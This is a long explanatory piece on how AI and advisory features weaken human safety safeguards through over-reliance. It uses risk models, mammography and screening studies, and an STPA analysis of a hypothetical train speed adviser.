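- **Attention allocation:** Reviewers spend most of their effort checking the hazards on the list. That is a task they can finish, whereas a search for missing hazards has no obvious end.
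- **Confidence asymmetry:** An engineer who thinks of a hazard that the AI didn't mention may doubt it and leave it out.
- **Time compression:** Managers see the AI produce a draft in minutes and shorten the schedule.

The last of these is a staffing decision, and Siddique argues that managers can end up repeating it. A rushed analysis can look exactly like a thorough one, so managers see no loss of quality and have a reason to shorten the schedule again.

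The paper estimates the combined effect with a simple model. Let *h* be the share of hazards that an engineer would find alone and *a* the share that the AI finds. If the engineer reviews the AI's draft, the expected share they find together is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *t* × *h*,

where *s* is the fraction of the engineer's ability that remains after the first three effects, and *t* is the fraction of the usual time available. The formula assumes that the engineer keeps every real hazard the AI found.

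Siddique supposes that the engineer alone would find 85% of hazards and the AI 65%. The first three effects leave 80%, 30% and 70% of the engineer's ability, so *s* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. Managers cut the work from 40 hours to 24, so *t* = 0.6. The result is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68.

The engineer and the AI together find 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would find alone. Without any of the four effects, they would find about 95%.

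Siddique acknowledges that these inputs are illustrative estimates, not measurements. Some may be too pessimistic. For example, the model assumes that an engineer who spends 30% of their effort looking for new hazards keeps only 30% of their ability to find them, but people often find the most obvious hazards first. Lack of time does not seem to be the main problem in this example. In the model, restoring the full 40 hours would raise the result only from 68% to 70%, because the engineer would still spend most of that time checking the AI's list.

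The paper compares four ways of dividing the work, again using assumed values:

| Arrangement | How people and AI divide the work | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI drafts the analysis and a person reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | People and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | People do the analysis and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
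| Human-initiated exploration | A person finishes an analysis, then asks the AI what is missing | 90% |

Part of the gap between 88% and 68% comes from staffing, because the 88% figure is for three human analysts and the 68% figure is for one. With three reviewers, serial dependency would reach about 73%. With one analyst, independent analysis would reach about 84%, slightly below the 85% that the analyst would find alone. In the model, doing the human work first still gives better results, but a company that bought AI to save money may not want to pay for the extra analysts.

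Siddique's formula implies that a tool's capability affects whether it helps or harms, although the paper says this depends entirely on how people use it. Under the same assumptions, reviewing an AI draft becomes better than working alone once the AI finds about 84% of hazards. The paper gives this threshold as 74%, which doesn't match its own formula. If the AI found 90%, the person and the AI together would find about 91%. Older tests cited in the paper suggest that language models were well below the threshold. In one, only 19% to 37% of the hazard scenarios that four models produced were valid. Newer models may do much better, so a company would need to test its own tool on an analysis where experts already know most of the hazards.

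### AI-written workplace safety documents

Companies also use AI to write instructions for workers, such as how to cut the power to a machine before repairing it. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, a US company that sells workplace safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. According to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026), 36% said they had seen an AI-generated safety document with an error such as an outdated rule or a missing step. One in five connected a mistake of this kind with something going wrong, most often a near miss (11%), while 3% reported serious injuries.

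These figures can't show how often AI documents cause harm. Workers may not know who or what wrote a document, or whether a mistake in it caused an accident, and several people may have described the same event. The 3% who reported serious injuries would be only about 15 people. The reported results also don't include an error rate for documents that people wrote, and the sponsor sells products to companies worried about safety.

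Of the 399 respondents who knew how their employer produced safety documents, 51% said it used AI to help write them. Among company leaders, 74% said somebody independently reviewed AI-drafted documents before use, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. The groups may have worked for different companies, so their answers don't necessarily contradict each other. But in EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026), Herbert Post, a TRADESAFE vice president, said leaders may assume someone has checked a document when the people closest to the task know that nobody has.

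If he is right, a company can lose a check without deciding to drop it. Writing a procedure made a safety officer think through each step and perhaps walk over to the machine. Once AI writes the draft, the officer and the supervisor may each rely on the other to compare it with the machine. Only 18% of respondents said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety documents.

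## Calculating whether a feature raises or lowers total risk

A feature can help people deal with some hazards while leading them to overlook others, so its effect on safety depends on whether it helps with more hazards than it causes people to miss. The small model used here illustrates the comparison with invented figures that don't describe any real product.

### A company with 1,000 hazards a year

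Suppose a company runs many factories like the one with the cracked hoist bracket, and 1,000 hazardous situations arise in them each year. Without the ranking tool, technicians miss 10% of these.

The company then introduces the tool, which covers the half of all hazards that leave traces in the maintenance records, such as worn bearings. For 99% of these, it sends a technician in time to fix the machine. The other half, such as cracked brackets, leave no trace in the records.

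| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Hazardous situations a year | 1,000 |
| *h*₀ | Share of hazards people miss without the feature | 0.10 |
| *c* | Share of hazards the feature covers | 0.5 |
| *r* | Share of covered hazards the feature handles | 0.99 |
| *h*₁ | Share people miss of the covered hazards the feature fails on | 0.6 |
| *h*₂ | Share people miss of the hazards the feature never covers | 0.25 |

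The number of missed hazards each year is

*N*[*c*(1 − *r*)*h*₁ + (1 − *c*)*h*₂].

The tool fails on five of the 500 hazards it covers, and the technicians miss three of those five. They also miss 125 of the 500 hazards it doesn't cover, which brings the total missed to 128, up from 100.

Before the company had the tool, technicians missed 50 hazards in each half. The tool therefore prevents 47 misses among the hazards it covers, but reliance on it adds 75 among the others.

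If the company reviews all 128 misses, it will find that the tool failed in three of them. The other 125 look like ordinary human mistakes, but only 50 of those would have happened without the tool. The company can't tell from examining a particular cracked bracket whether the technicians would have caught it before they had the tool.

An ISO 26262 controllability rating has a similar limitation because it is roughly a forecast of *h*₁, which accounts for only three of the misses in this example.

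### How much attention people can lose

The total stays at 100 when

*h*₂ = [*h*₀ − *c*(1 − *r*)*h*₁] / (1 − *c*) = (0.10 − 0.003) / 0.5 = 0.194.

Technicians could therefore become complacent enough to miss up to 19.4% of the hazards the tool doesn't cover, nearly twice their original rate, before the tool made the company less safe. Even a tool that never failed would raise this limit only to 20%.

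Making the tool more reliable can even raise total risk. Cutting its failures by a factor of ten prevents at most 2.7 misses a year. That gain disappears if the tool's better record leads technicians to miss just over half a percentage point more of the hazards it doesn't cover.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, warned that radiologists might unconsciously become less attentive as software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms became more dependable. They added that this might not happen, because cancers are rare in screening and the software seldom misses them, so radiologists might not see enough failures to notice an improvement.

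A pure convenience feature covers no hazards, so *c* = 0 and the formula reduces to *Nh*₂. Suppose the company buys an app that plans the shortest walk between machines. If technicians looking at their phones miss 11% of hazards instead of 10%, the company misses ten more hazards each year. Fixing the app's bugs can't offset those extra misses, because *r* no longer appears in the formula.

The app could also make the factories safer. If technicians used the time they saved to inspect more slowly and missed only 8% of hazards, the total would fall to 80.

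### Adding outages

Let *u* be the share of the time that the tool is unavailable and *h*₃ the share of all hazards that people miss during those periods. The total becomes

(1 − *u*) × 128 + *Nuh*₃.

If the tool is down for 2% of the year, or about a week, and technicians miss 20% of hazards during that time, the total is 125.4 + 4, or about 129. Outages barely change the result because they are short. Even if technicians missed every hazard during outages, the total would be about 145.

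This calculation assumes that hazards occur evenly through the year, but a storm that knocks out the server might also damage machines. If a tenth of the year's hazards occurred during outages, the total would be about 135.

### When a feature lowers risk despite complacency

Suppose the tool covered 90% of hazards instead of half, and every other value stayed the same. Technicians would miss about five of the hazards the tool covers and 25 of those it doesn't, for a total of 30, or about 34 including outages. They would be as complacent as before, but the company would miss only about a third as many hazards as it did without the tool. With these values and no outages, the tool lowers total risk once it covers more than about 61% of hazards.

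The case for a feature is stronger if it holds however complacent people become. If people stopped looking for hazards altogether, the company would miss *N*(1 − *cr*) of them while the feature was working. Technicians alone catch 90%, so if the feature caught more than 90% of all hazards by itself, the company would miss fewer than with technicians alone. An assessor could make this argument without measuring complacency, but outages would still need a separate calculation.

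All these totals give every hazard the same weight. A tool that prevents 100 oil leaks and lets one hoist fall has reduced the number of misses but may have caused a death. An assessor can allow for this by weighting each hazard by the harm it could cause.

In the MASAI trial, AI support improved the overall performance of breast screening. The AI sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, and gave the radiologists decision support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, so the share missed fell by about a quarter. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was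 98.5% in both groups.

Screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm, so catching a larger share of cancers doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones were missed. A better test is the rate of interval cancers, those that appear between screenings. It was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish a decrease. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel was encouraged that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it thought suggested a real benefit.

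The trial compared two complete ways of screening, so its results already include the effect of any complacency that developed among the radiologists during its 20 months of enrolment. England's National Health Service is now recruiting for a larger trial called EDITH, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that EDITH is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

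The Swedish result is a poor guide to non-safety features. The AI looked for the same disease as the radiologists, so *c* was close to 1. A route planner or a tool that ranks repairs covers few of the hazards that people watch for, so it provides less benefit to offset any loss of attention.

### Why multiplying miss rates understates risk

Multiplying the tool's 1% failure rate by the technicians' original 10% miss rate underestimates the company's risk. It predicts one missed hazard a year out of 1,000, while the model gives 128. The multiplication leaves out the hazards the tool doesn't cover and assumes that technicians look as carefully as they did before.

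In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses this kind of multiplication to argue that imperfect AI can still improve laboratory safety. If a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 40%, only 8% would get past both. Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on how people respond to the AI, and that the danger is greatest when the person's errors become correlated with the AI's. But he expects the errors to remain largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises.

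The 8% figure is too low if people and the AI find the same hazards difficult. Suppose half the hazards are easy and half are hard. The person misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and the AI misses 10% and 70%. Their average miss rates are still 20% and 40%. But the share of hazards that both miss is 0.5% for the easy ones and 24.5% for the hard ones, an average of 12.5%.

Strigini and colleagues give the general formula for two separate searches:

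*P*(both miss) = *P*(machine misses) × *P*(person misses) + covariance.

The covariance is positive when hazards that are harder for the machine also tend to be harder for the person. In this example it is 4.5 percentage points, the difference between 12.5% and 8%.

Relying on an AI feature can make a person miss more hazards than they would alone. For example, a person working alone might miss 20% of hazards, and the AI might miss 40%. If the person comes to rely on the AI and misses 60% of the hazards it misses, the combined miss rate is 40% × 60%, or 24%, even if they act on everything the AI finds.

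Both problems appear in an experiment reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). Twenty mammogram readers examined 60 cases with marks from detection software, and 19 others examined the same cases without the marks. Half the cases contained cancer, and the researchers chose many cancers that the software had missed.

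| Cancers | Missed by readers without the software | Missed by readers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked by the software | 10% | 19% |
| Left completely unmarked | 54% | 79% |

Readers without the software missed far more of the unmarked cancers than of the correctly marked ones, so people also had difficulty with the cancers the software missed. Readers with the software missed even more of the unmarked cancers. After Alberdi and colleagues excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays, the miss rate for unmarked cancers was 46% without the software and 67% with it.

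The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the test contained far more cancers and software errors than a clinic would see. But many readers who used the software seem not to have noticed how badly it was performing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought its marks were more useful than in an earlier trial, where it had missed a much smaller share of the cancers.

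Newer software may still tend to miss the same cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, a newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The improvement was therefore in cancers that radiologists were already finding. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, so even perfect software might not have found them.

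Engineers can use this overlap to decide what to improve. In an invented example by Strigini and colleagues, readers using the software miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cases to a tenth lowers this only to 18.7%, although nine in ten cases are easy. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. Even if the software never missed a cancer, readers would still miss 16.6%, because they sometimes dismiss a correct mark. The factory model leaves out these dismissals, so it is too favourable to any feature that only gives advice.

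Hiding the software's results, as in the head-scan study, prevents some of the reliance. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. A high AI score sent the case to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. But hiding the results doesn't help with cancers that are hard for both people and software to detect.

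### The values researchers have rarely measured

Developers can measure *r* by testing a feature on known cases. The other values depend on people or on the mix of hazards in a particular workplace, so they are harder to measure.

Even *h*₀ can be uncertain. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, points out that a clinical trial can't observe all its misses, because researchers don't know about a cancer the radiologist overlooked until it shows up later. A factory has the same problem with a cracked bracket that nobody has noticed and that hasn't broken yet.

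Several experiments, including those on unmarked cancers, have measured *h*₁, but its value changes with how people use the software. In Kunar's experiments, people with no medical training missed fewer cancers overall when they searched each image before seeing the software's marks. However, Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people searched less of an image when they knew that the software's marks would follow. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) found that a strong warning about the software's mistakes reduced over-reliance, while a milder one had no effect.

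The closest evidence for *h*₃ comes from the colonoscopy studies of doctors working without AI after a period of using it. The studies recorded how often doctors found growths, but nobody knows how many they missed.

Researchers have rarely measured *h*₂, although it matters most in the factory example. Raising *h*₂ by one percentage point adds five misses a year, while raising *h*₁ by the same amount adds only 0.05. To measure *h*₂, researchers would have to compare how often people miss the same uncovered hazards with and without the feature.

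Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) came close to this calculation in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*. They had 16 readers examine 57 chest X-rays with and without an artificial lung nodule. Simulated software always marked the nodule correctly but ignored other abnormalities. Readers were slightly worse at detecting those other abnormalities when the nodule was present, scoring 0.65 instead of 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

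The marks may not have caused this loss, because finding one abnormality can make people worse at finding others even without software. The loss did not differ significantly from the loss in earlier experiments without marks. But readers were somewhat more reluctant to report other abnormalities with the marks, and Berbaum and colleagues thought the readers might have been searching less for them.

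Experiments outside medicine also suggest that *h*₂ can rise. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a thesis on visual search, found that helpful cues drew attention to the cued items and made people worse at finding targets without cues. The tasks were short, so they can't show how much a technician would overlook after a year of using a ranking tool.

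## Finding reliance hazards before a feature is deployed

Before a feature launches, an assessor can identify the human safeguards it might weaken and test the most important ones in a trial. Nobody can measure at that stage how a year of use will change the people who rely on the feature.

Suppose a rail company plans to install an AI that advises train drivers on speed to save energy. It uses the timetable, the gradients and the train's position to choose a target speed, which it shows on a screen in the cab. It can't operate the power or the brakes, and drivers are free to ignore it. Real driver advisory systems do a similar job. First Great Western, a British train operator, finished fitting one to two of its fleets in 2011. That system advises the speed a train needs to reach the next timing point on time, which is typically below the limit for the line, according to Rail Technical Strategy's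 *Driver Advisory Systems (DAS)*.

### Why failure analysis misses the problem

In a failure modes and effects analysis, an assessor lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects. The speed adviser might show too low a target, too high a target, or no target. A low target makes the train late, and a blank screen wastes electricity. A high target looks more serious, but the assessor expects the driver to keep obeying signals and speed limits. All three failures seem benign, so the adviser gets the lowest safety class.

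The assessor considered several ways the adviser could fail but assumed that the driver's behaviour would stay the same. The analysis therefore can't find a hazard that begins with a change in that behaviour. It also leaves out the case where the adviser works perfectly, because it covers only failures.

This approach is common. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes hazard analysis largely in terms of the causes and consequences of system or component failures. It also notes that safe designs may incorporate "predictable human interaction", which, like a controllability rating, is a forecast of human behavior.

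In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain that engineers can analyse components separately only if each one behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole system. In 2012, a Tupolev aircraft landed in a crosswind in Moscow, so softly that the switches detecting weight on its wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft, therefore would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner, but the aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. Leveson and Thomas use the accident to show how a design can be unsafe without a component failing.

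A separate safety function makes reliance on a convenience feature harmless only if it covers the hazards that people stop catching. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that adaptive cruise control is not critical by itself because a separate collision-avoidance function manages safety. On this view, engineers can use capable but unpredictable AI for convenience and keep the safety function simple. But the paper explicitly leaves out human-AI interaction. In the San Antonio crash, emergency braking did not activate for the stopped car, so safety depended on a driver who was looking away.

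### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers people and organisations as well as equipment. Analysts start with the outcomes they want to prevent and work backwards, rather than starting with a component's faults.

**Losses and hazards.** Analysts first agree on the losses that matter, such as death or injury, and then list the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss under worst-case conditions, such as a train travelling too fast for the track. A distracted driver is a possible cause of that hazard, not the hazard itself.

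Analysts next draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who controls what and what information they receive in return. A signaller controls the signals, and a driver controls the train's power and brakes. The driver gets feedback from the speedometer, the track ahead and the feel of the train, and the new adviser adds a target speed. The diagram can also include the managers who decide how much training drivers receive.

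**Unsafe control actions.** For each action, analysts ask when it could create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities, which for braking could include:

- The driver does not brake for a temporary speed limit.
- The driver brakes to a stop in a tunnel while the train is on fire.
- The driver brakes too late for a red signal.
- The driver releases the brakes before the train has slowed to the limit.

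Analysts must state the situation as well as the action, because stopping a train is usually safe but could be deadly during a tunnel fire.

Finally, analysts identify **loss scenarios**, which explain why somebody might take an unsafe action or why a correct action might not work. For example, a train driver might misread a sign, or might brake in time but fail to stop because the rails are slippery. Leveson and Thomas also include decision-making that becomes inadequate over time, so analysts can consider lost skill at this step.

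Analysts can follow the steps and still overlook reliance. The handbook mentions complacency and overreliance in one line of a long list of human factors, and recommends involving a human-factors expert.

### Modelling what the operator believes

In a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, France (2017) developed Engineering for Humans, an extension of STPA that helps analysts understand why an unsafe action might seem appropriate to the person taking it. *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten, 2021) summarises the extension's prompts under three questions: how the operator chose the action, what they believed about the system, and how they came to believe it.

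In *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016) used this approach on a car that helps to park itself. They considered why a driver might not brake when the parking system fails to react to an obstacle. The driver might think the system is on after it has switched itself off, expect it to brake, or not know that the obstacle is in the car's path. Even a driver who knows the system is on, sees the obstacle and can tell that the car hasn't reacted may be waiting for it to act.

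The analysts also distinguished a driver who wrongly believes the path is clear from one who knows they aren't sure. The unsure driver has a reason to check, but a feature that always shows a confident answer could take away that reason even when there is an obstacle in the path.

Green and colleagues compared four versions of the parking system with increasing automation. They found five unsafe actions by the computer in the least automated version and 28 in the most automated, while the number of unsafe driver actions stayed between 38 and 44. Automating more of a task may therefore not shorten the list of human mistakes to consider, although these counts don't measure how likely any of the actions are.

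A train driver could similarly believe that the adviser has received today's temporary speed limits, that it will lower its target speed for them, or that the track ahead has none. Months of correct advice would support all three beliefs, even if the adviser's supplier never intended it to show temporary limits.

### Misuse analysis and barrier analysis

In a foreseeable-misuse analysis, assessors ask how people might use a product in ways its maker did not intend. Car makers already do this under SOTIF, the approach that Abbaspour and colleagues applied to hands-off driving. For the speed adviser, an assessor might predict that some drivers will follow the screen instead of looking for speed signs.

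The prediction should influence the design as well as the manual. US investigators of the fatal Tesla crash in Williston found that the car's design permitted overreliance and let the driver use the automation contrary to the manufacturer's guidance (Dobbe, 2022, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*).

Misuse analysis is less helpful when people lose a skill through correct use, and SOTIF has the same gap. Misuse analysis can also miss managers' decisions. A manager who shortens training because drivers have an advisory system may only be acting on an advertised benefit. *DAS*, a trade article on railwaysignalling.eu, lists a cut of three to six months in basic driver training among the benefits of driver advisory systems.

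Process industries such as oil and gas often use barrier analysis. Engineers draw a bow-tie diagram with an unwanted event, such as a gas leak, in the middle, barriers that could prevent it on the left, and barriers that could limit the harm on the right. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, explain how the Norwegian energy company Equinor includes safety-critical human tasks as well as equipment among its barriers.

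They suggest that an AI tool can be a barrier itself or affect how well equipment and people perform as barriers. They name over-reliance and loss of skill as possible problems, but say companies still need practical tools for applying the approach.

Barrier analysis is a good way to identify the human safeguards, but an assessor may not connect those safeguards to a feature with an unrelated purpose. Ringstad and colleagues give the example of software that helps operators diagnose a plant's condition during a flood of alarms, which is clearly linked to a safety task. An energy adviser has no obvious link to obeying signals, so an assessor would find one only by asking what else the driver uses while watching for signals. The assessor can then use STPA to help explain how the adviser might change what the driver does.

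### Safeguards around the speed adviser

Suppose the rail company's existing safety case depends on drivers seeing red signals and braking for them, obeying temporary speed limits, and knowing each route well enough to brake in time in fog or on wet rails. The table lists changes the adviser might cause.

| Human safeguard | Attention | Practice | Time | Staffing and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
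| Braking for red signals | Drivers look at the screen instead of the track | Drivers meet fewer red signals because trains are better timed | Following the target adds work near junctions | Supervisors ride with drivers less often |
| Obeying temporary speed limits | Drivers stop looking for signs | Drivers stop memorising the day's limits | Managers allow less time to read notices | Staff who brief drivers get other duties |
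| Knowing the route | Drivers pay less attention to landmarks | Drivers seldom choose their own speed | Managers schedule fewer practice runs | The company shortens route training |

Reliance hazards identified before deployment are possibilities to investigate, and some may be wrong. In *Assessing the impact of driver advisory systems on train driver workload*, Verstappen, Pikaar and Zon (2022) used a simulator and eye-tracking to study two kinds of advisory system at Netherlands Railways. They report that neither route information nor coasting advice harmed safety performance or reduced attention to the trackside, compared with a fixed timetable. Route information significantly improved safety performance.

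This is good evidence that an extra screen need not distract drivers. Simulator runs provide less evidence about the practice and staffing columns, which depend on months of use and on managers' decisions. Verstappen and colleagues also advised companies to consider whether drivers might have too little to do.

That concern is greater when the train drives itself. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) examined automatic train operation with a driver still in the cab. Its analysis of Swedish operations suggested that drivers would monitor more and face more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. These findings may not apply to an advisory system, which leaves the driver in control of the train.

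### Wrong, absent and normal advice

An advisory system could give wrong advice because it lacks data. Traditional systems rely on fixed schedules and can't respond to temporary operational restrictions, according to Global Railway Review's *Real-time Connected Driver Advisory Systems to enhance European railway operations*. Suppose engineers impose a 50 km/h limit one morning, but the system still shows 100 km/h. A train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 410 metres to slow from 100 to 50 km/h. If the driver notices the limit only 200 metres before it begins, the train enters the restricted section at about 80 km/h.

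Advice may disappear when drivers most need help. *Connected Driver Advisory System* explains that standalone advisory systems stop operating when disruption puts a train far off its timetable. If a signalling failure caused the disruption, the railway may also be using special procedures to keep trains moving. These procedures have few engineering controls and depend on people following them and communicating well, according to *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a strategy document from Britain's rail regulator, ORR. The driver could lose both the advice and much of the usual automatic protection on the same day.

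Normal advice could reduce risk by timing trains so that they meet fewer red signals. If each driver met 600 red signals a year instead of 1,000, the total number missed would rise only if drivers became more than two-thirds more likely to miss each one. But drivers would also get less practice at stopping for red signals, and those trained with the adviser might never learn to judge their speed without it.

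### From hazards to tests

These scenarios suggest two hazards that the company should investigate before launch.

**A train exceeds a temporary speed limit.** This could happen if the adviser's data omit the limit and the driver trusts the screen.

- *Requirement:* Drivers who regularly use the adviser must obey limits missing from its advice at least as reliably as drivers who don't use it.
- *Test:* After a trial of several months, the company puts both groups in a simulator and leaves a temporary limit out of the adviser's data without telling them. This is a seeded-failure test.

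Even if all 60 drivers in the trial group obeyed the limit, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5% at 95% confidence. The test could reveal a serious loss of attention, but it couldn't show that drivers almost never miss a limit. If drivers in the trial did miss the limit, the company could redesign the screen to go blank wherever the adviser hadn't received that day's limits.

A train could pass a red signal if disruption diverts it, the adviser shuts down, and a driver who is out of practice brakes too late.

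- *Requirement:* Drivers must be able to stop correctly at signals on every route they may have to drive, including diversions, without the adviser.
- *Test:* The company switches the adviser off during a simulated diversion and compares drivers' braking with their results from before the trial. It compares new drivers with others who trained without the adviser.

This withdrawal test can't reveal a skill that would take five years to fade, so the company would need to repeat it after launch.

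How much both hazards matter depends on what else protects the train. Britain's Train Protection and Warning System, which can brake a train that passes a red signal, removed an estimated 85% of the risk from these events on the main line, according to ORR. No one has died in a main-line accident caused by a train passing a red signal since the 1999 regulations that required the system took effect.

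Protection still has gaps at signals without the equipment. On some older trains, the equipment can also stop working without alerting the driver. The equipment checks speed at the most critical permanent limits and on the approaches to buffer stops, so an assessor can't assume that it will enforce a temporary limit. A newer system that continuously supervises speed could provide much better protection, as long as staff enter the train's braking data correctly. The same adviser might therefore need testing for one line but not another.

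### What rail guidance covers

Rail guidance on advisory systems helps an assessor more with data than with reliance. RSSB's *Interface Requirements for Connected Driver Advisory System* (2018), a British rail industry standard, sets requirements for exchanging data between the company that runs the track and those that run the trains. Good data connections would make a speed limit less likely to be missing from the data, but they wouldn't show whether a driver notices when one is missing.

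ORR mentions advisory systems as a way to give drivers real-time information. Its broader advice on introducing technology calls for careful assessments of signallers' workload when control centres take over more track. In some cases, staff combined workstations and left a signaller with an unmanageable workload. A rail company could likewise check how an advisory system changes drivers' whole job, even though the system performs only one task.

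### Questions for a first screening

A company can use the questions below to decide whether a feature needs a fuller analysis. They draw on these methods and on the evidence about monitoring, skill loss and staffing, but they are not a checklist from an existing standard.

| Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Which human safeguard could the feature affect? | The safety case, work procedures and interviews with the people who do the task |
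| How could it change attention, practice, time or staffing? | Observations from a trial, training plans and the savings promised in the business case |
| Would people notice if it were wrong? | A seeded-failure test with experienced users |
| Could they work without it when conditions are difficult? | Outage records and a withdrawal test |
| What might they miss while it works normally? | A comparison of how well people catch hazards outside its scope, with and without it |
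| What else would prevent harm, and how serious would a miss be? | The coverage and reliability of other protections, plus incident records |

The business case is easy to overlook as safety evidence. If managers justify the adviser partly by promising shorter training, they are already proposing to change a human safeguard. Interviews are useful because written procedures may omit some of what people do, as with the pharmacists' check in San Francisco.

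### When to reopen a classification

An assessor may correctly decide that a feature needs no further analysis, but the reasons can stop being true. The company should review the decision after events such as these:

- **Managers remove a check or shorten training.** The original assessment may have counted on both.
- **A new group starts using the feature.** Recruits may never have done the job without it.
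- **People use its output for another decision.** A signaller might use the adviser's predicted arrival times to decide whether a farmer can take a tractor across the track.
- **The feature gains more control.** The adviser might begin to set the train's speed itself.
- **Another protection changes.** A train with weaker automatic protection may depend more on its driver.

Britain's railways have precedents for some of these reviews. ORR monitors exemptions from train-protection rules to make sure they remain valid after changes to signals, trains or speed limits. *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, by McLeod, Walker and Mills, examines the risks of using an existing in-cab warning system for new purposes.

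An advisory feature could also plausibly be given control later. RSSB's *Driver Advisory Systems Board* describes a long-term strategy of moving from connected advisory systems, traffic management and new train-control technology to automatic train operation. Evidence that drivers stay attentive while following advice would not show that they stay attentive when the train sets its own speed.

Using estimated arrival times at a crossing could have serious consequences. In 2016, a train hit a tractor and trailer at Hockham Road after a shift supervisor failed to notice the train and gave the tractor driver permission to cross. The supervisor was not using an energy adviser, but the accident shows why an estimate good enough for saving electricity may not be good enough for deciding when somebody can cross.

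### Does every feature become safety-relevant?

If any change in behaviour were enough to make a feature safety-relevant, almost every labour-saving feature would qualify. STPA can make this problem worse, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, in case the safeguard doesn't work. Phillips and colleagues used STPA to study truck drivers who ignored diversions at a Dutch port, and found 92 unsafe actions and more than 400 scenarios that could explain them. A company that did this for every office tool would have little time left to analyse its most dangerous equipment.

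The long list was more manageable than it looks, since the researchers designed 29 measures that together addressed all the scenarios. But companies still need a way to decide which features deserve this much work. A reasonable threshold has three parts:

1. The assessor can name a human safeguard that the safety case depends on.
2. There is a plausible way for the feature to weaken it.
3. The change could have a material consequence because other protections would not reliably prevent serious harm.

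An app that shows drivers the canteen menu would normally fail the first part of the test. The speed adviser passes it on a line where drivers must spot temporary limits without automatic help, but might fail the third part on a line where another system reliably enforces those limits. A shift-swapping app could pass if the safety case depends on rested drivers and the app lets them work too many nights in a row.

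"Plausible" should require some evidence, such as a planned training cut, an experiment on a similar task or a change seen during a trial. Assessors using this threshold can still miss safeguards that nobody has written down, which is another reason to interview the people doing the work.

When a feature passes the threshold, the company needs to investigate the affected safeguard, but it doesn't necessarily have to put the feature in a strict safety class. The speed adviser doesn't need the same engineering as the brakes just because some drivers may rely on it. The company may find that a short simulator test or a decision to keep the existing training is enough.

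### Would different analysts find the same hazards?

There is little evidence on how consistently analysts find reliance hazards. Leveson and Thomas report that, in many comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods found, plus others. They also report that in some cases only STPA identified the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. These claims come from the method's developers and compare STPA with older methods, so they don't show whether two teams using STPA would produce the same list.

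In the port study, Phillips and colleagues first used France's prompts, then reconsidered one unsafe action using questions based on a different theory of human behaviour. The new questions suggested explanations missing from the first list, such as a driver heading for a closed terminal to see whether it was really closed. If different prompts can change the results for the same researchers, different teams might disagree even more.

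Better guidance may help. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to develop scenarios, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps. Researchers could test the method by giving several teams the same feature and comparing their scenarios with one another and with problems that later appear in a trial. The teams should work separately and without a shared AI-written hazard analysis, since they might otherwise agree only because they started from the same incomplete draft.

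## Measuring reliance once a feature is in use

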